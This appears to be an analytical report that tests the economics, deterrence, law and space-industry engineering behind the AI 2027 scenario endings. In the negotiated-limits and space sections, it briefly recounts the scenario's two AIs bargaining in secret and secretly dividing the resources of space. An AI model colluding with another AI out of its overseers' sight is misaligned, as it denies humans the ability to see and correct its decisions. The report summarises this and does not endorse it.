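In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson examines how the leading country in AI could come to dominate without attacking anyone. He calls the post speculative. He argues that growth could keep accelerating once AI and robots can replace workers, and illustrates this with the formula

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

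where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. A larger economy grows faster under this formula, so its lead widens. If one country starts at 1 and another at 0.8, the second will have reached only 2.9 by the time the first reaches 10 (this report's calculation). Under ordinary exponential growth at equal rates, the ratio between them would never change.

The formula assumes that countries don't trade with each other. If the other countries do trade among themselves, they grow as one bloc, and their 75% of world output would let them outgrow the United States, which has 25%. A country would therefore need more than half of world output before it could outgrow the rest of the world. Forethought considers reaching that share plausible because Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and it puts the United States at about 70% after a similar rise.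 That figure works if the ratio of American output to everyone else's rises eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, which gives 73% (this report's calculation). Multiplying the 25% share itself by eight would give an impossible 200%.

No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would damage its economy. Forethought imagines output falling to a third of its previous level everywhere and argues that a leader might accept this because fast growth would soon make up the loss. At one doubling a year, recovery would take about 19 months (this report's calculation), and being short of chips for that long could put a country at a disadvantage in an arms race.

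Davidson finds the spread of technology a more convincing objection. Other countries can copy a discovery more cheaply than the leader can make it, and can reverse-engineer any robot they manage to buy. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by helping foreign factories build the new machines. He concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop the technology from spreading. He thinks an American-led bloc that extended today's export controls on chips would be the most likely to try.

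A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argued that secrets would spread much more slowly once AIs did the research, because no human would know them or be able to spy. The commenter thought even a small country with a long enough head start could outgrow everyone if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo. Davidson also deliberately leaves out military intervention, so neither argument shows that rivals would let a country outgrow them.

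Forethought also considers whether a single company could come to own more physical capital than everyone else combined. A company with $1 trillion of it would have to double that every month for nine months to pass the others' roughly $400 trillion. Davidson thinks this is unlikely and notes that the company's own government would have strong security reasons to step in.

### Whether authoritarian states would build faster

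*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives two reasons why authoritarian countries might industrialise faster. These countries could make their people consume less and reinvest more, and they might be more willing to ignore environmental rules. If so, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect power to shift away from democracies, perhaps decisively. A January 2026 Forethought podcast discusses whether such a country could still win the industrial race after losing the race to advanced AI.

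The savings rate could make a large difference. Binder gives doubling times of about a year for a country that reinvests everything and about 20 months for one that reinvests half. After five years, the first would be 32 times its starting size and the second eight times (this report's calculation).

But democracies can also save a lot when they feel threatened. The United States devoted well over a third of its output to the Second World War at the peak. A democracy with a robot economy could also let its people consume more every year while reinvesting most of the growth in output. A government gains little from ignoring environmental rules if equipment shortages are what delay its projects. The argument is plausible, but MacAskill and Moorhouse state it as a possibility and don't estimate how large the advantage would be.

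China has more immediate advantages. It generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, and Eurasia Group's *Overpowered* says it has mastered the batteries, motors and power electronics that robots need. This is good evidence that China could build a robot economy, but not that it would if the United States held back.

### Nuclear weapons

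The Second World War is the best evidence for the premise that output decides military power. The United States built around 300,000 military aircraft, about four times as many as Japan. Evidence from the nuclear age supports the premise much less. The Soviet Union matched the American nuclear arsenal with an economy that was at most a little over half the size, and North Korea deters far richer countries. Forethought's podcast suggests that having twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. Countries have taken roughly 30 years to double their output, but an economy can also be twice as large because it has twice as many of the same machines, without better technology.

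*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how supporters of a race for dominance answer this objection. They argue that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile, and Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to give a decisive advantage even against nuclear deterrents.

Building more interceptors would help against random misses, but not against a decoy that fools all of them. Suppose a country launches 600 warheads, roughly China's stockpile in 2025, and each interceptor has an 80% chance of a hit. With five interceptors per warhead, the chance that any warhead got through would be about one in six. But if 5% of the warheads carried a decoy that fooled every interceptor, 30 would arrive no matter how many interceptors the defender built (this report's calculations). Superintelligent designers might solve the decoy problem, but the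 attacker in *AI 2027* also has a superintelligence, and the scenario's new missiles are harder to intercept.

Building the shield would also be dangerous. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that a country with effective missile defence could strike first without fearing retaliation, so its rivals might attack before the defence was ready. In a November 2026 podcast from Forethought, the researcher Avi Parrack expects the United States to build weapons in space that could threaten deterrence but to hold back from using them, although its rivals could not count on that.

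### Attacks on the zones, and foreign suppliers

Fear of falling behind can be a reason to build a zone, but it can also be a reason to attack a rival's zone early, since a government doesn't need to match a zone it can disable. Zones are large, visible from space and dependent on power lines, so they are easy targets for sabotage or missiles. In the slowdown ending, American cyberattacks slow Chinese AI progress by 40%, partly by disrupting supplies from outside. China also considers war if it can't get a slowdown. A government could spread out its factories or defend them, but both would take resources away from growth.

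Foreign suppliers can stop a zone without an attack. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* says China has a "chokehold" on critical raw materials and on inputs that robots need, such as magnets and batteries. China used this power when it cut the flow of rare earths after the American tariffs of April 2025. The United States also depends on its allies for robots. Foundation for American Innovation's *The State of Industrial Robotics* (2026) finds that Japanese and European firms account for about 85% of traditional industrial robots.

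An alliance is the obvious reply, and the United States and its allies together have more than half of world output. But the allies would have to agree to help build an economy that might later outgrow theirs. Forethought notes that members of a winning bloc might fear some of them would break away and outgrow the rest.

### Negotiated limits

An agreement to limit the zones would remove the main reason for them, as in *AI 2040*, where both countries accept a cap on growth. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, ways to verify a deal are already in development in December 2027. The scenario describes the main obstacle as political, because neither side wants to be seen as giving in. The treaty comes only in July 2028, after the two AIs have bargained in secret.

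Some people who study China disagree with the assumption that it would never slow down. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin calls this assumption one of the biggest misunderstandings about AI in the United States and China. Xiao Qian, writing for Tsinghua CISS, a Chinese research centre, sees AI safety as one of the few areas where the two countries can still cooperate. These are individual opinions that don't bind the Chinese government.

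The two governments have made one relevant promise. In 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reports that China had resisted this for months. Neither side had to give up any factories to make the promise, so it is weak evidence that they would accept a limit on growth.

Advanced AI might make a stricter agreement easier to keep. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that AI could help monitor arms control and rapid growth might ease conflicts over scarce resources. Inspectors could also see large zones in satellite images, although they couldn't easily tell from the images whether a factory makes delivery drones or military ones.

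### What governments suspend in an emergency

Democracies have suspended ordinary rules quickly in war. In May 1940, the British Parliament took one day to pass a law that gave the government control over people and property. The United States stopped making civilian cars about two months after the attack on Pearl Harbor. The public could see the danger in both cases, whereas the governments in *AI 2027* act on warnings about weapons that most people haven't seen.

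The Defense Production Act is the main American law for directing industry towards defence. Congress passed it in 1950, shortly after North Korea invaded South Korea, as Schadlow notes in *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*. The act drew on the War Powers Acts of the Second World War, according to *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (2026), and Congress has gradually widened the act's definition of national defence.

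The act still gives the President two main powers over production, as the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains. The President can make companies accept government orders and fill them before other orders, and can offer loans, loan guarantees, subsidies and purchase commitments to pay for new capacity. Neither power suspends environmental reviews, state permits or local zoning.

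A priority order could still move a zone to the front of the queue for large transformers, though another customer would then wait longer. Priority would no longer be enough once the zone needed more transformers than the factories could make.

The original act also let the government requisition property, control wages and prices, and settle labour disputes, but Congress let those powers expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. Even during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. In the slowdown ending, the government uses the act to give OpenBrain five times as much computing power as its Chinese rival. It could plausibly do this by making cloud companies serve OpenBrain first, but taking their chips would be closer to the expired power to requisition property.

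Congress may narrow the law further. In April 2026, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would allow priority orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. U.S. Congress records show that the bill would also limit control over the civilian distribution of any material to one year, plus an extension of up to 180 days. If a zone doubled every year, that control would expire after about one and a half doublings, even with the full extension. A President who believed the warnings in *AI 2027* could easily declare an emergency, so the time limit would matter more than the emergency requirement.

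### What officials have said and what they have waived

American officials often cite competition with China when they talk about AI, but this has rarely led them to waive a rule. In May 2026, President Trump postponed an executive order on AI oversight because he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", according to JBizNews' *Trump Pulls AI Oversight Order at the Last Minute*. The postponement kept a new rule from taking effect but didn't waive any existing ones. Even within the administration, competition doesn't always come first. The same month, Treasury Secretary Bessent told Fox News that the government's job was "maintaining safety", as The Daily Signal reported.

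| Government action | What it does | Does it waive a rule? |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 order on data centres | Speeds up federal reviews and offers federal land | Partly; state permits still apply |
| April 2026 decision that natural gas capacity is essential to defence | Allows loans, purchases and subsidies | No |
| May 2026 delay of the AI oversight order | Postpones new oversight | No |
| Defence Department's 2027 budget request | Asks for about $30.4 billion under the Defense Production Act | No |
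| House bill on the Defense Production Act | Includes a section on waivers for critical minerals | It could, if Congress passes it |

The budget request is large compared with the at least $13.1 billion that Congress has provided for the Defense Production Act since 2020. It includes $6.4 billion for strategic and critical materials and $5.6 billion for missiles and munitions. Some of the act's money has gone to ordinary energy projects. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported in October that the latest funding would help build a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York.

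The national-security argument has so far led towards more restrictions on robots. In September 2025, the US Commerce Department began investigating whether imports of robots and industrial machinery threaten national security. Such an investigation can lead to tariffs, which would protect American robot makers but raise the cost of equipping a zone.

Ordinary budget rules still apply to weapons. According to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, a stopgap spending law that Trump signed in September 2026 bars the use of defence funds to start new production or raise production rates until 11 December, unless Congress passes a full-year budget first. If that law were in force when the zones opened, the Pentagon could not use its regular budget to order a new type of drone from the zones' factories.

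## Checking the step from factories on Earth to industry in space

In both endings of *AI 2027*, expansion into space begins around 2030. In the slowdown ending, rockets start launching and people terraform the solar system. In the race ending, drones pour out of the zones in late 2029 to speed up manufacturing for space exploration, and by 2035 trillions of tons of planetary material have become satellites.

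Kokotajlo and colleagues explain the move in a footnote: "For the resources." They add that if the AI wants to preserve the Earth, it can use Mercury and the asteroids instead. They don't describe a launcher, a first site or a first factory, so a reader has to work out the engineering. The motive is easy to believe, because the Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, and an economy that stayed here would eventually reach the planet's heat limit. In the slowdown ending, the two AIs secretly divide up the resources of space in July 2028, two years before the rockets launch.

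The slowdown ending gives no tonnage or date for terraforming, so it can hardly be wrong about either. But terraforming would be a larger job than the industry in the race ending. Giving Mars Earth's air pressure would take about 4,000 trillion tonnes of gas. A trillion tonnes is roughly the mass of one rocky asteroid nine kilometres across, or one part in 330 million of Mercury (this report's calculations). The race ending needs only a few such asteroids, far less than a planet.

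### Counting the doublings

Rockets now put roughly 3,000 tonnes a year into orbit. Growing to a trillion tonnes a year would take log₂(10¹² / 3,000), or about 28 doublings, and an error of a third in the starting figure would change that by less than one doubling. To get there in five years, launch mass would have to double about every two months, while it has recently doubled every two or three years.

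The table shows when the running total of launches would reach a trillion tonnes, assuming launches start at 3,000 tonnes a year at the beginning of 2030 (this report's calculations).

| Doubling time of yearly launch mass | Total reaches a trillion tonnes |
|---|---|
| 1 year | Late 2057 |
| 7.6 months | Early 2048 |
| 4 months | Late 2039 |
| 2 months | Early 2035 |
| 1 month | Mid-2032 |

Starting from today's rockets somewhat understates what the robots in the race ending could launch, because by 2030 their economy is enormous and could switch factories to building launchers. People now extract about 100 billion tonnes of materials a year. If the robots could launch a tenth of that in 2030, they would need fewer than seven more doublings, one every nine months, to reach a trillion tonnes a year (this report's calculation). The timetable would then be reasonable, but the energy would be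 a problem.

### Lifting a trillion tonnes

Freeing a kilogram from a planet's gravity takes at least v²/2 joules, where v is the escape velocity in metres per second. For the Earth, v is 11,200, so the minimum is 63 million joules. The table shows the minimum energy needed to free a trillion tonnes from each of four places and compares it with the world's current energy use of 20 TW (this report's calculations).

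| Where the material starts | Energy per kilogram | Energy for a trillion tonnes | Time at present world energy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 63 megajoules | 6.3 × 10²² joules | 100 years |
| Mercury | 9 megajoules | 9 × 10²¹ joules | 14 years |
| Moon | 2.8 megajoules | 2.8 × 10²¹ joules | 4.5 years |
| Asteroid nine kilometres across | 15 joules | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ joules | 13 minutes |

Launching a trillion tonnes from the Earth over five years would take at least about 400 TW. Solar panels covering an area the size of Canada could supply that, and the race ending has much more of the planet covered by 2030. But rockets use far more than the minimum. SpaceX's Starship, the largest rocket flying, burns about 1,100 tonnes of methane to put roughly 100 tonnes into low orbit. Launching a trillion tonnes would take ten billion flights, or 63 a second for five years, and about 80 times the world's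 proven reserves of natural gas. If factories made the methane with electricity and lost half the energy in the process, they would need about 7,000 TW, more than panels on all the Earth's land could deliver (this report's calculations). Reaching an orbit around the Sun would take still more energy than reaching low orbit.

An electric launcher, such as a long magnetic track, would waste much less. But on Earth, its cargo would hit thick air at more than 11 kilometres a second. The Moon and Mercury have weaker gravity, plenty of sunlight and almost no air. A plan on this scale therefore has to use material and power from beyond Earth, which would supply only the first machines.

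The table shows asteroids needing almost no energy because it leaves out the energy needed to change orbits. Moving material from the asteroid belt towards the Sun can take several megajoules per kilogram. Satellites could stay in the belt, but sunlight there is about an eighth as strong as at the Earth's distance from the Sun, while at Mercury it is almost seven times as strong as at the Earth's distance.

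### Von Neumann's machines and the NASA study

Engineers have worked for more than forty years on the idea of sending a small factory that copies itself into space, and the theory behind it is older. The mathematician John von Neumann informally described a machine floating in a "sea" of spare parts. Using a memory tape to identify the parts it needs, the machine picks up parts, throws back the wrong ones and joins the right ones together until it has built a duplicate. It then copies its tape into the duplicate and switches it on. Von Neumann's formal proof was for a different model, a grid of squares that can each be in one of 29 states, where a pattern can build a copy of itself.

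This work answered people who thought self-copying machines were logically impossible. But Freitas and Gilbreath (1982) point out in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* that the machine in the sea doesn't have to make its parts, which are already fairly advanced. If the parts are advanced enough, copying becomes trivial. Their example is a robot that "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into another robot that is otherwise complete.

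A ten-week NASA summer study in 1980, whose report Freitas and Gilbreath edited, tried to design a factory that would make its own parts from lunar soil. In the design, a 100-ton "seed" lands on the Moon. Five robots melt the soil into a floor of basalt slabs, others mine, and a roof of solar cells supplies the power. In Freitas and Zachary (1981), the seed has a 1.7-megawatt power supply and is 120 metres wide. It takes a year to set up and can then make 100 tons of its own components each year.

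The argument for factories that copy themselves is strong. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes an earlier exercise in which a 100-ton lunar plant that could not copy itself would need 6,000 years to make a million tons of solar cells. By this report's calculation, the whole job would take about 16 years if the number of plants doubled every year for ten years before any of them made cells.

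Freitas and Zachary write that the factory's output could pass 4 billion tons a year after 18 years, roughly the industrial output of all humanity at the time. This assumes that every machine helps to build the next copy, so new equipment starts working before a copy is complete. If each factory instead builds its own copy and the number doubles every year, output after 18 years is 13 million tons, about 300 times less (this report's calculation). Freitas and Zachary also chose the one-year copying time and the 100 tons as trial values, and they call their numbers for the components "only crude estimates".

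The design's weakest point is closure, the share of its own parts that the factory can make. Freitas and Zachary cite earlier studies of space manufacturing that reached 90–96%, with the rest shipped from Earth as "vitamin parts" such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) gives only 80% for an earlier factory estimate, and notes that a fully closed factory would be heavier. Even 95% closure would not be enough for long. At 4 billion tons a year, the 5% from Earth would be 200 million tons, about 67,000 times what rockets now launch each year (this report's calculation).

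The last few percent are also the hardest to make. Freitas and Zachary calculate that to get past 90% closure, a factory has to process between 2 and 14 kilograms of lunar soil for each kilogram it builds. Full closure takes 45 kilograms if the designers use only 18 chemical elements, and almost 3,000 if they use the 84 elements of American industry. A superintelligence could help a great deal, because designing machines from a few common elements is mostly an intellectual problem. It would still have to make the parts, and *Are self replicating machines feasible* adds that full closure includes every tool needed to make them.

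### Starting with crude machines

*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) proposes starting industry on the Moon without landing a complete factory. The first set of equipment weighs about 7.7 tonnes and can't copy itself. It uses poor alloys to make cruder machines, which weigh two and a half times as much for the same work, and each later generation improves on the one before. At first, people on Earth operate the robots remotely. Earth also sends electronics, but the lunar factories make 90% of their own by the third generation and all of them by the sixth, with computer chips last.

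In Metzger and colleagues' model, the industry becomes self-sufficient after 12 to 41 tonnes of landings over about 20 years. It then has between 156 tonnes of equipment with 60 humanoid robots and 40,000 tonnes with 100,000 robots. They expect it to roughly triple every year after that. By this report's calculation, growing from the larger figure to a trillion tonnes would take another 15 or 16 years, for a total of about 35 years.

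The pace depends on how quickly the machines can make their own weight in parts. The model assumes that each 3D printer makes about half a kilogram an hour, but commercial printers of the time made 0.10–0.15. At the slower speed, each generation could take ten years. Metzger and colleagues give the example of a 300-kilogram printer that makes 0.1 kilograms an hour and runs 70% of the time. They say it needs about three months to make its own weight, but it needs about six (300 / 0.1 / 0.7 ≈ 4,300 hours). They suggest casting most parts in moulds instead, which would be faster.

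Metzger and colleagues call their assessment "very rough" and leave out the cost of developing the technology and operating the robots. They expected robots to reach human-level reasoning only by 2050. That isn't an obstacle in the endings of *AI 2027*, where superintelligence arrives first, but the robots would still need chip factories. Metzger and colleagues assume that robots will one day build chip-printing machines on the Moon as easily as people build them on Earth. The most advanced machines now weigh well over 100 tonnes each, more than everything the plan would land. The lunar ones would be simpler and make worse chips, but nobody has shown how small such a production line could be.

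A more recent design has a similar gap. *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023) proposes an eight-tonne seed probe that needs no further supplies, but its robots can't make some of their own tools, including the lenses that concentrate sunlight. The number of lenses on board therefore limits how far the work can spread.

### Taking Mercury apart

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), a paper about why we see no aliens, contains the best-known calculation for dismantling a planet. In its scenario, robots start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. They use the power to launch material, turn it into mirrors and solar collectors in orbit, and beam the energy back to launch more. Mercury is gone after 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last four.

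Readers can check the first steps by hand. A square kilometre of panels at Mercury's distance from the Sun receives about 9 gigawatts of sunlight. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of this sunlight becomes useful power and that a tenth of the useful power goes into launching material. That is enough to launch 34 kilograms a second, or 5.3 million tonnes in five years. If half of this mass becomes collectors weighing 3.9 kilograms per square metre, they cover 680 square kilometres (this report's calculation).

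Each five-year cycle therefore returns hundreds of times the energy spent on it, and the five years the model allows for turning rock into collectors limit growth. With that delay, the collecting area doubles about every eight and a half months. In a simplified version of the model, which runs slightly slower than the original, the robots lift their first trillion tonnes after about 16 years, and the last of it becomes satellites five years later. If processing took six months instead, they would lift it within three years (this report's calculations). Considering energy alone, the race ending's date is therefore possible.

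But Armstrong and Sandberg don't model factories. They assume that any task people can do can be automated, and they don't count the time or material needed to build the smelters and launchers that process the rock. If processing takes six months, this equipment would have to double every six weeks. The paper also treats self-copying machines and AI as plausible "over the next few millennia", so it doesn't support a date in the 2030s.

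Heat is another difficulty for the full plan, and thequantummilkman criticises this part of the paper in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*. Removing all of Mercury takes at least 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. If the launchers lost just an extra tenth of that energy as heat on the ground, mostly within four years, the surface would reach about 4,000 °C, hot enough to boil iron. Removing a trillion tonnes over five years would produce about 7 watts of waste heat per square metre, even if all the energy for processing also went into the ground. That is negligible next to the sunlight on Mercury (this report's calculations). The objection is serious for dismantling the planet in 31 years, but it doesn't affect the smaller claim in *AI 2027*.

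### What exists in December 2026

Starship reached orbit for the first time on 28 September 2026, on its 14th flight. One of the upper stage's six engines shut down early, and SpaceX's commentator announced that the ship would not go to orbit, but the controllers then changed their minds (Foust, 2026, *Starship (finally) reaches orbit*). The ship completed nearly two orbits and released its first working satellites (Boyle, 2026, *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight*).

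The next orbital flight, on 13 November, delivered 26 Starlink satellites, but the booster went down in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded (Associated Press, *SpaceX’s Starship Soars Into Orbit Ater Booster Explosion*, 2026). *SpaceX Catches Starship In Landing After Orbital Flight for First Time* (Jewett, 2026) reports that SpaceX caught the returning upper stage a day later, the first time it had done so after an orbital flight. SpaceX had caught boosters before, but it has not yet recovered both stages from the same orbital flight. Cheap, frequent launches depend on flying the same vehicles again quickly.

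Manufacturing is much further behind. Astronauts have used a plastic 3D printer on the International Space Station since 2014 and a metal one since 2024. An instrument on NASA's Perseverance rover made 122 grams of oxygen from Martian air. The space company Blue Origin has made solar cells from simulated lunar soil in a laboratory on Earth. Nobody has made a machine part from lunar soil on the Moon, let alone a machine that makes parts.

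| Plan | Who announced it | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Two prototype satellites with AI chips by early 2027 | Google | Ordinary rockets |
| Up to a million satellites working as data centres | SpaceX, in an application to the US regulator | Starship flying very often |
| Factories on the Moon and a magnetic launcher for AI satellites | Elon Musk, as an ambition | Lunar mining, metalworking and power |

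The first two plans would put chips made on Earth into orbit, so they would increase launches without adding to closure. Musk has talked about launching a million tonnes of satellites a year, which is more than 300 times the present rate but 20 doublings short of a trillion tonnes.

### Delays that remain however clever the planner is

A spacecraft takes about three days to reach the Moon. The lowest-energy direct path to Mercury takes 105 days, with a launch window about every 116 days. Reaching Ceres, the largest object in the asteroid belt, takes about 15 months, and launch windows are also about 15 months apart. Real probes have been much slower. NASA's Messenger took more than six and a half years to enter orbit around Mercury because it flew past planets repeatedly to save fuel. A robot economy with plenty of fuel could avoid most of that delay, but getting there in under 105 days would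 take far more energy per trip.

These times matter most while the first supply chain off the Earth is still incomplete. Suppose a factory on Mercury needs five parts it can't make, and each need is discovered only after the previous part arrives. Each part waits 58 days on average for a launch window and then travels for 105, so the five delays add up to more than two years (this report's calculation). On the Moon, the same five parts might take a few weeks. A superintelligence could test the factory in simulation and send generous spares, but some faults would probably show up only in real dust and vacuum. The Moon is therefore the better starting point for a writer who needs speed, even though it has less sunlight than Mercury and nights that last two weeks in most places.

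A late start matters little over a century of exponential growth, but it matters a lot in a story that ends in 2035. Armstrong and Sandberg make the usual argument for ignoring a late start. They write that the details are "not all that important" as long as the feedback loop works, because a few more cycles make up for almost any slow beginning. This is right about the distant future, since a two-year delay moves every later milestone by only two years if growth continues at the same rate. But losing two of the story's five years would leave about five and a half weeks for each of the 28 doublings, instead of two months.

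The reply also assumes full closure, because a factory that still needs parts from Earth can eventually grow only as fast as launches from Earth do. The date of full closure is therefore the most important date for a writer to give, and neither ending gives it.

Sending a larger seed is the most practical way to save time. Growing to a trillion tonnes takes 33 doublings from 100 tonnes, but only 20 from a million. Metzger and colleagues estimate that landing one kilogram near the Moon's poles requires launching about four into low Earth orbit, so a million-tonne seed would take some 40,000 Starship flights. That is a huge number today, but a small one for an economy that already makes a million robots a month. With that seed in place and fully closed by the end of 2031, the lunar industry would reach a trillion tonnes in the summer of 2038 if it doubled every four months, or at the end of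 2051 if it doubled every year (this report's calculations).
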